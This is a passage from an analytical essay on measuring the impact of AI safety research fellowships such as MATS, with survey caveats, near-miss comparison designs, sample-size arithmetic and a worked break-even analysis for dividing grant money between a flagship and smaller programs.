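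Even the share of people in the survey working to make AI more capable depended on who was included. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected it to 1.4% after removing people who had finished too recently or answered too late. Including the late answers would have made it 4.1%.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. In one recent cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents were counted as being at an AI safety organization and 100% as being at a frontier lab. These categories must overlap heavily, so the percentages don't show how respondents were divided among types of employer.

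Programs need to measure every cohort the same length of time after the program ends. In the same survey, 33% of that recent cohort had published something since MATS, compared with 83% of a cohort two rounds earlier, because the recent fellows had had less time.

Kairos avoided the problem of missing replies by having an AI agent search for past participants and then checking every match by hand. But it doesn't give the total number of participants, so we can't calculate a placement rate from its 80 placements. The rate would be 8% if it searched for 1,000 people and 4% if it searched for 2,000. Even a known rate would be little help in judging whether SPAR is worse than MATS, since many SPAR mentees are studying and may not want a full-time job yet.

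Kairos believes it caused a large part of these career changes, based on surveys before and after its programs and on how many of the people had taken part only in those programs. That is better than assuming credit for all 80, but a student who attended only SPAR may have been about to apply for safety jobs anyway.

### Would the person have entered, and would the job have stayed open?

A placement adds someone to the field only if the person would not have entered it without the program and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

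Suppose 80 of 100 fellows get safety jobs, but 50 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway. The program has brought in 30 people. If 20 of those 30 took jobs from equally good candidates who then left for other work, the field has gained only 10 people. It gains more if some of those candidates find other safety jobs instead.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates how many people began working on AI safety because of its introductory course. Of 342 participants, 18 were already working on AI safety when they enrolled, and 123 were doing so later. BlueDot attributed only about 20 of the additional 105 directly to the course. The rest were already interested, though the course may have helped them start sooner.

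In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance of that could reasonably have answered "possibly," so a funder can't use the percentage to work out how many papers MATS caused.

Thomas-Walters gave more weight to another finding, that 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. She argued that such motivated people were the most likely to enter the field anyway, so MATS might be measuring how well it selects people instead of how much it helps them. This is a good reason to want a comparison group, but it doesn't settle the matter, since people may be willing to work unpaid because they believe they can't get into the field any other way.

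The second question is harder because only employers can answer it. None of the 17 programs had published anything on it. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire an alumnus, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this person had not applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest to answering it, with 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

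How much a program adds by placing someone in a job probably depends on the job. A research vacancy with dozens of qualified applicants would usually have gone to someone nearly as good, while an operations job with only two qualified applicants might have stayed empty for months. Founders are a different case because they create jobs. MATS quotes Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn saying that the organization almost certainly would not have happened without the program. To judge how much that added, a funder would need to ask whether Apollo's donors would otherwise have backed an equally good organization.

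A program's value also depends on how it helps people. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had made the difference, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make someone more useful in any job, whereas a stronger résumé may only help them beat another candidate, though it can also save an employer weeks of searching.

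### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who were barely admitted with those who barely missed. Selection near the cutoff is noisy, so the two groups should be much alike except that one was admitted. A program could make this comparison with records it already has.

1. **Choose the outcome.** The main one could be working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. The program should list which jobs count and publish the list, with a date on it, before anyone looks up results.

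2. **Get permission to use the data.** People supplied their applications so that the program could choose fellows, not study their careers. For past applicants, the program needs fresh consent or a documented assessment that its legitimate interests justify the new use. It should replace names with codes before the analysis and never report on individuals. Future application forms can include a consent box, with a promise that the answer won't affect admission. Asking before the decision is better, because people who later get good jobs may be more willing to agree.

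3. **Pick the groups.** Include everyone near the line who got an offer, even those who declined it. Leaving them out would make the groups less alike, since people with better options are the most likely to decline.

4. **Look up outcomes.** One person can collect job titles and start dates from public profiles, remove any mention of the fellowship and pass the list to someone else. The second person decides which jobs count without knowing who got in.

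5. **Compare.** The simple version subtracts one group's success rate from the other's. A regression discontinuity design instead plots outcomes against application scores and looks for a jump at the admission line. If careers improve gradually as scores rise but leap at the line, the program probably caused the leap.

At MATS, passing the central screening only means that the streams will consider an applicant. Someone just above that cutoff still has little chance of a place, so any jump in outcomes there would be small. It would be better to compare the last person each stream admitted with the next person on its list.

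Many near-miss applicants will attend another fellowship. For example, yeedrag went to Astra after being rejected by MATS. A study that counted yeedrag as a near miss would partly be comparing MATS with Astra, and finding no difference could mean that both programs work. Dropping such people would make the comparison worse, because it would remove some of the strongest applicants from the comparison group. The study should keep them and record where they went. Knowing what MATS adds beyond an applicant's next option is useful to a funder choosing between MATS and other programs.

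### How many people a study needs

Suppose 60% of fellows and 45% of near-miss applicants work in AI safety at 18 months. A study should usually have at least 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. It should also use the 5% level, meaning it would report a difference only one time in 20 if there were none. The number of people needed in each group is

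n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from 80% power. So

n = (1.384 + 0.587)² / 0.15² ≈ 173.

The study needs 173 fellows and 173 near-miss applicants. A full regression discontinuity would need roughly three times as many, because it has to separate the jump at the admission cutoff from the general effect of higher scores. If the true difference were only five percentage points (60% against 55%), even the simple comparison would need more than 1,500 people in each group.

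No small program can measure its effect quickly. If Pivotal compared 25 fellows with 25 near-miss applicants, it might find the expected difference of 15 points, but the margin of error would be about 27 points either way. That result would be consistent with a program that helps a great deal or one that does slight harm. So when a small program reports no significant difference, this isn't evidence enough to conclude that it doesn't work.

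Pivotal, ERA and LASR Labs have about 75 fellows between them in a typical round. If a joint study used only the half closest to the admission cutoff, it would need five rounds to reach 173 fellows. The programs would have to agree on what counts as success, compare each program's fellows with that program's own near-miss applicants, and then combine the differences. They would also have to match names across programs, since someone ERA rejected may be a fellow at Pivotal. Talent Commons could eventually help with the matching. The result would show whether these programs help people on average, but not which one helps most.

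MATS could do much of this alone. Three cohorts of 120 a year would provide 180 fellows from the half of each cohort ranked closest to the admission cutoff. Three waitlists the size of the last one would provide up to 189 applicants who narrowly missed, minus those who later got places. If MATS kept its streams' old rankings, it could also look back at the 446 fellows it had supported by the time it advertised its summer 2026 cohort, most of whom applied at least 18 months ago.

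### Kidd's objections

Kidd defended MATS in the discussion that followed the audit, saying that it mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers faster and doesn't aim to be the only reason they get hired. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and another 14% by one to six months.

This is a fair objection to using a single yes-or-no outcome. If a fellow starts a safety job after six months and a near-miss applicant starts one after 12, both count as successes at 18 months, and the study finds no benefit. Yet if MATS sped up 100 people by six months each, the field would gain 50 years of work. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the time until someone's first safety job is easy to measure, so a study could test Kidd's claim directly by recording start dates.

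Most of Kidd's other objections were to another participant's suggestion that MATS admit some applicants at random. He expects very powerful AI within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. MATS also can't make its volunteer mentors take someone they don't want. The most important results, such as new organizations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program.

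Thomas-Walters replied that the short time available favored her design, since it doesn't change who is admitted or disrupt any cohort. She is right. No mentor has to accept anyone new, and the delay matters much less when the fellows finished a year or more ago. Kairos also now estimates that its most promising participants begin doing valuable work within about five to nine months, so 18 months should be long enough to see many of the early results.

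Other readers raised a harder objection, that comparing people near the admission line will miss most of a program's value if a few exceptional fellows produce it. Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said its programs are mostly for the best three participants, who may often achieve more than the other 12 combined.

Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for someone who would easily have gotten a job at Anthropic anyway, but less so for a founder who met a co-founder or found an idea during the program. A near-miss study therefore can't show whether MATS should exist, but it can show what happens when MATS admits a few more people, which is what a funder paying for additional places needs to know.

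Kidd also doubted that outside evaluators would necessarily do better than Coefficient Giving's staff. Judging whether research reduces AI risk takes expertise that is hard to hire, and easy measures such as paper counts can mislead. Critics replied that choosing grants and measuring a program's effects are different skills. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be best, and said MATS was updating its own impact analysis. Counting how many people have safety jobs, and when they started, takes far less expertise than judging their research.

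A program could run a retrospective study privately and publish the result only if it is flattering. It should therefore publish its plan for the study first, and preferably give the data to someone outside the program.

### Letting a lottery decide close cases

Random admission would give a cleaner answer, because the two groups would differ only by chance. Suppose MATS admits 90 fellows as usual and fills the other 30 places by lottery from 60 applicants it considers about equally good. Each cohort would add 30 people to each group, so a study would reach 173 per group after six cohorts, or two years at three cohorts a year.

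Development researchers regularly do this with training programs. The World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps*, for example, includes a randomized trial of a coding bootcamp in Medellín, Colombia.

Opponents think it is unfair for a draw to decide who gets a place that could shape a career. Supporters reply that the last few places already depend partly on luck, and that a program can explain the rules before people apply. One supporter suggested giving applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying they had qualified for it.

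The lottery can also respect mentors' preferences. A willing mentor could name two applicants she would be equally happy to supervise and choose between them by coin flip. Mentors with a clear favorite would choose as they do now. The study would take longer, but the program would lose very little, because applicants would be chosen at random only when a mentor had no preference between them.

Another participant proposed randomly assigning applicants to different programs and comparing their progress. Applicants willing to attend either MATS or Pivotal could take part without anyone losing a place. This design comes closest to showing whether a flagship or smaller programs work better, but outcomes probably differ much less between two good fellowships than between attending a fellowship and attending none. Detecting a five-point difference would take more than 3,000 people in total, so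 outcome data are unlikely to show funders which of two good programs is better.

### ML4Good's published assessment

Jack S, ML4Good's program director, said the audit had prompted the organization to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. Other programs may have similar documents that they have shown only to funders.

ML4Good's assessment would have done better than most of those from the 17 programs, which did not include ML4Good. It includes the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond, the full cost per outcome, and caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to add one for its next cohort.

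Estimating results for people who don't respond is sensible, and MATS could copy it. The estimate still depends on a guess about why they didn't respond, which a program can check by looking up the public profiles of 20 of them chosen at random.

### Early signs of failure

A funder usually has to renew a grant before 18-month results exist. For a growing flagship, the first thing to check is whether the last fellows admitted to each cohort are doing much worse than the others. If MATS accepted only 50% of extension applications from the last 30 in each cohort, but still more than 80% from the rest, it would probably have outgrown its supply of good applicants or mentors.

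Another early warning sign for a flagship is many mentors leaving after one cohort, or returning but wanting fewer fellows. In MATS's 2024 survey, alumni generally got less from mentors who had very little time or less mentoring experience. A flagship that grows by adding such mentors should ask fellows how often they met with their mentors.

The clearest sign of a problem at a small program is that its first-choice applicants keep declining its offers and going to MATS instead. This may be fine if their replacements do well, but it suggests that the program isn't reaching people MATS misses. Another sign is that all its good results come from one mentor, who could leave. A very small cohort can also be a problem, since 82% of alumni in the MATS survey said other fellows were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value.

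When a fellow goes on to another fellowship instead of a job, the outcome is harder to interpret. It counts as a success for a program that prepares people for MATS, if the program stated that goal beforehand. In a cohort of 12, one person changes any percentage by about eight points, so a funder should read about the individual fellows before worrying about the rate.

### What to record from the first cohort

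A new program can't evaluate itself well later if it doesn't keep the right records now.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Application | Current work, experience in AI safety, career plans, and consent to follow-up |
| Selection | Each reviewer's score before any discussion, the final ranking, and the reason for any exception |
| Offers | Who accepted, who declined, and where they went instead |
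| End of program | Work produced, hours spent with the mentor, and whether the mentor would supervise again |
| 6, 12 and 18 months after the decision | Employer, role and start date, for fellows and near-miss applicants alike |
| When an employer hires a fellow | Who else was a finalist, and what the employer would have done without this candidate |

BlueDot could compare its participants' work before and after the course because its application form had asked for most of the information in the first row. ML4Good asks applicants to commit to completing surveys after its bootcamps, which is easier than trying to get responses from alumni a year later.

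Scores are worth keeping only if they mean the same thing from one round to the next. Someone experienced in hiring technical staff described a recruitment round that failed because the interviewers disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final scores didn't show the disagreement. A program can check for this by having two people separately score the same 20 applications.

For a program with 25 fellows and 25 near-miss applicants, looking up everyone three times at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours.

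## Dividing $4 million between a flagship and smaller programs

Suppose a funder has $4.08 million for additional fellowship places next year. Kidd put the cost of one more MATS fellow at $40,800, so the money would fund 100 more places at MATS. Four new programs could offer fewer places for the same money, because each would have its own fixed costs. Nobody has measured several of the numbers needed to compare these options, so the table shows which ones are assumptions.

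| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more flagship place | $40,800 | Kidd's statement |
| Fixed costs of each new program | $300,000 a year | Assumed |
| Other costs per fellow in a new program | $36,000 | Assumed |
| Places in four new programs | 80 | Calculated |
| Share of the flagship's additional mentoring taken from elsewhere (a) | 0.4 | Assumed |
| Share of the new programs' mentoring taken from elsewhere (b) | Unknown | Break-even value calculated below |

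The four new programs would spend $1.2 million on fixed costs. The other $2.88 million would pay for 80 fellows, or 20 in each program. Including fixed costs, each place would cost $51,000.

### The break-even condition

Some mentors would have supervised a fellow in another program anyway, so their places add no mentoring. Without those places, the flagship adds 100(1 − a) and the new programs add 80(1 − b). The new programs win only if

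(1 − b)/(1 − a) > 100/80 = 1.25.

If a is 0.4, the flagship adds 60 places. The new programs add more only if b is below 0.25, meaning fewer than five of each program's 20 fellows have a mentor who would otherwise have supervised someone elsewhere.

| If a is | b must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (the new programs can't win) |
| 0.3 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, calls a break-even point like this a switching value. Knowing it means the funder doesn't need an exact estimate of b. The funder may be able to tell whether b is nearer 0.1 or 0.5 just by phoning a new program's mentors.

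MATS has turned down many researchers as mentors. This strengthens the case for new programs only if those researchers can supervise well and MATS would keep rejecting them. MATS could instead accept some of them, which would lower *a* and make the flagship harder to beat.

### What if the flagship's price has risen?

Kidd gave the $40,800 figure in November 2025, when *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (Howard and Tremlett, 2025) asked charities how they would use more money. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute. For summer 2027, it is offering a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute, a total increase of $16,200 per fellow.

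If Kidd's price covered the whole earlier package and other costs haven't changed, a place now costs $57,000. The budget would then buy about 72 flagship places, and the new programs would be the better choice with b as high as 0.46. The true increase in cost is probably smaller, since fellows may not use all their compute.

New programs might also have to offer more to attract good fellows. If their cost per fellow rose by the same $16,200, they would have only 55 places and would need b below 0.22, close to the original 0.25. So the higher price helps new programs only if they can recruit without matching the MATS package, as the Cape Town fellowship did.

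### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table returns to the $40,800 price and keeps a at 0.4. Each row changes one other assumption.

| Change | b must be below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Half the new programs' fellows are people the flagship would have missed, and each achieves 20% more than the next person on its waitlist | 0.32 |
| The new programs' average project is worth 85% of a flagship project | 0.12 |
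| One in four new programs closes after a year, and its second-year money is lost | 0.14 |
| One in four closes, but the funder has kept its second-year money | 0.25 |

Reaching new people adds less value because MATS already has a waitlist. Adding 100 places over three cohorts would mean about 33 more per cohort, and MATS waitlisted 63 people for summer 2026. If a new program recruits someone MATS would not have reached, the gain is therefore only the difference between what that person and the next person on the waitlist would contribute.

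But the waitlist is much shorter in some subjects. The figures in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* imply that only 13 people on the waitlist chose policy and strategy, and five chose technical governance. If a funder wanted 20 more governance fellows in one cohort, MATS might run out of people its mentors had ranked. Each place at a separate program that found its own applicants could then be a full addition to the total.

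If the new programs' projects were worth only 75% as much as the flagship's, the new programs could at best tie with the flagship, even if none of their mentors came from elsewhere. But the flagship's additional projects may also be weaker than its average. Commenting on *Results of an Informal Survey on AI Grantmaking*, someone familiar with MATS's selection thought the last fellow admitted might be worth less than 80% of a typical one if MATS chose from a single ranked list, which it doesn't. If the flagship's additional places were worth 80% of its average, new programs with average projects would do better than the flagship with b below 0.4.

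Closure after a year doesn't affect the first cohort, so the last two rows assume that the funder spends another $4.08 million in the second year. The flagship then provides 200 places over two years. The new programs provide 80 places in the first year and an expected 60 in the second, for a total of 140 instead of the 160 they would provide if none closed. If the funder still has the closed program's money, it can make up the loss by buying 25 flagship places. In practice, it would lose a little because it can't recover what the closed program spent on setup.

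A one-in-four chance of closing within a year is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Charity Entrepreneurship expected one in five of the charities it had helped start to close eventually (*After launch. How are CE charities progressing?*, 2023). But those founders received training, help finding a co-founder and a seed grant, and several readers thought the reported success rates were too good to be true.

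### Enlarging small programs that already exist

Existing small programs already have directors and application systems. If they could add places for $36,000 each, the budget would buy 113. Let c be the share of their additional mentoring that comes from elsewhere. They beat the flagship when

(1 − c)/(1 − a) > 36,000/40,800 ≈ 0.88,

and they beat the new programs when

(1 − c)/(1 − b) > 36,000/51,000 ≈ 0.71.

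If a is 0.4 and b is 0.25, existing programs add more places than either alternative whenever c is below 0.47. New programs can add more than existing ones if they find many more unused mentors. For example, if b is 0.1 and c is 0.4, the new programs add 72 places and the existing ones add 68.

Existing programs can't use $4 million at this price. The Cape Town organizers had room for only nine fellows beyond those they could pay for, and those nine would have cost $184,500 in total. If Pivotal, ERA and LASR Labs each enlarged a cohort by half and Cape Town went from 10 fellows to 15, they would add about 40 places for $1.44 million. Further growth would probably require more managers and larger offices. A funder should spend about the first third of the money on these programs, then compare the flagship with new programs for the rest.

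Existing programs can run out of money too, as AI Safety Camp did, so a funder should check that a program can pay its current staff before paying it to grow.

### What the count leaves out

tilmanr, in *tilmanr's Shortform*, argued that the field should focus on creating new programs. A reader agreed that a wider variety of fellowships would attract and suit more people, but replied that this wasn't enough to show that new programs should come first. The count can help a funder weigh variety against the number of places.

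If a and b are both 0.4, the flagship adds 60 places and the new programs add 48. *The Green Book 2026* recommends asking how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to change the decision, and whether past evidence makes that size likely. The funder has to decide whether the new programs' range of research is worth giving up 12 mentored fellows. Giving them up might be reasonable for four programs in subjects with almost no mentors at MATS, but it would be hard to defend for four more interpretability programs. The funder can write down the answer and the reason for it without inventing a score for variety.

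The chance of getting an exceptional fellow is harder to judge. Kidd says that 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organizations or teams, but nobody knows whether a new program would do better or worse. The commenter on the grantmaking survey guessed that researchers who fit the same glowing description can differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000, in which case one exceptional fellow could matter more than the 12-place gap.

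If each fellow had a 1% chance of being exceptional, 60 places would have a 45% chance of including at least one, and the new programs' 48 places would have a 38% chance. The new programs would match that 45% if their rate were 1.25%. No selection data could distinguish 1% from 1.25%, so a funder shouldn't split the money based on a guess about exceptional people. More specific evidence can justify a choice, however. For example, if a mentor has already trained two founders, that is a good reason to fund that mentor's stream, wherever it is.

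Putting a dollar value on each researcher doesn't help either. The survey's 50 usable responses implied a median value of $125,000 for an additional alignment researcher, with a very wide range. The flagship would cost $68,000 per place if it added 60 places, and the new programs would cost $85,000 per place if they added 48. Both look worth funding by that standard, but respondents were valuing a typical MATS graduate, not the next one, and the survey's author advised against using the results as more than a rough starting point.

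### What to ask before dividing the money

A few answers could change the split.

| Question | Answer that would change the split |
|---|---|
| To MATS: What would 30 more fellows cost in the next cohort, including the compute they are likely to use? | More than $51,000 each. New programs at the assumed cost would then be cheaper per place. |
| To MATS: Who would mentor them, and what would those mentors do otherwise? | At least 80% of the mentoring would be new. New programs then can't win on the count. |
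| To an existing small program: What would you spend with and without the additional fellows? | More than $40,800 for each additional fellow. The program then needs to take less mentoring from elsewhere than MATS does. |
| To a new program: Which mentors have agreed, and what would they do otherwise? | More than a quarter of the mentoring would come from elsewhere. The money should then go to MATS unless the new program has another clear advantage. |
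| To everyone: Who else might pay for these places? | Another funder would pay anyway. The grant may then add no places at all. |

The last question is especially important for MATS, which Kidd described as well funded by Coefficient Giving even while he was asking for donations. The autumn cohort he was raising money for went ahead. Small programs can also seek funding from Coefficient Giving, whose *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers fellowships and other mentorship programs.

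Applicants' forecasts will tend to be optimistic. *The Green Book 2026* tells officials to raise estimated costs and lower estimated benefits according to how wrong similar forecasts have been. An established program can supply its last three forecasts of cohort size and cost alongside the actual figures. A new program has no such record, so the funder could use the errors in similar programs' forecasts.

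### Paying in stages

A funder doesn't have to commit the whole budget before getting these answers. The amounts below are an example, based on the assumed prices.

| Purpose | Amount | When to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Planning grants for two proposed programs | $60,000 | Immediately, so organizers can recruit mentors |
| 40 places at existing small programs | $1,440,000 | When every place has a named mentor |
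| 30 places at the flagship | $1,224,000 | When MATS has given a current price and named the additional mentors |
| One new program with 20 places | $1,020,000 | When calls to its mentors put b below 0.25 |
| Reserve | $336,000 | Only for overruns, or to close a program properly |

If a is 0.4, b is 0.25 and c is 0.3, this plan adds 61 places after displacement, compared with 60 if all the money goes to the flagship. That difference is far too small to justify the plan. The reason to stage the money is to keep $1.02 million uncommitted until the funder knows more about the new program's mentors. If neither proposal passes, that money can buy 25 places at MATS.

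The funder could also pay the new program in parts. It would get $300,000 for fixed costs once its mentors had signed up, then $36,000 for each fellow who accepted a place. If only 12 accepted, the funder would keep $288,000.

Grant conditions should test something the program needs. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 to the Cape Town fellowship on condition that it raised another $35,000, though the organizers expected the foundation to drop the requirement. A condition like that tests whether organizers can raise money, but for a new program, a minimum number of committed mentors would usually be a better test.

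The funder should set the date and criteria for renewal before the first cohort starts. Arkose, a young nonprofit that introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety, closed in 2025 after spending a year applying to all the major funders in its area and getting little feedback, often none. In its survey right after a first call, 78% of respondents said the call had sped up their involvement, but Arkose couldn't tell why this hadn't persuaded funders. A new fellowship should know at least three months before its money runs out whether it will get more.

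### When to stop or merge a program

Stopping a program is cheapest before launch. If a proposed program can't find enough additional mentors during its planning grant, the funder loses $30,000 instead of $1.02 million. After the first cohort, the funder should stop paying if most mentors don't want to return and the organizers can't name replacements. The reserve can cover three months of fixed costs, about $75,000, while staff help fellows finish their projects and hand over their records.

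Merging makes more sense when the mentors and fellows are good but the program is too small to justify its overhead. Moving a program of 20 into an existing one could save up to $300,000, enough for about eight more fellows. The merger adds more mentoring than it loses if at least 71% of the program's mentoring continues after the move. Before deciding, the funder should ask mentors whether they would stay, because some may have joined only because the program wasn't part of MATS.

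A program's work can also continue under another organization without a full merger. Open Philanthropy closed its funding program for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, which it thought had a strong team and a good record. A small fellowship could similarly hand its mentors and applicant list to another organization.

If the problem looks temporary, the program can skip a cohort. The Future of Life Institute stopped accepting fellowship applications for fall 2026 while it reconsidered the program, and gave no date for reopening. An institute with other work can pause a program more easily than a standalone fellowship can, because the fellowship's staff will look for other jobs. A small program should pause only with a restart date and enough money to keep the people it needs.
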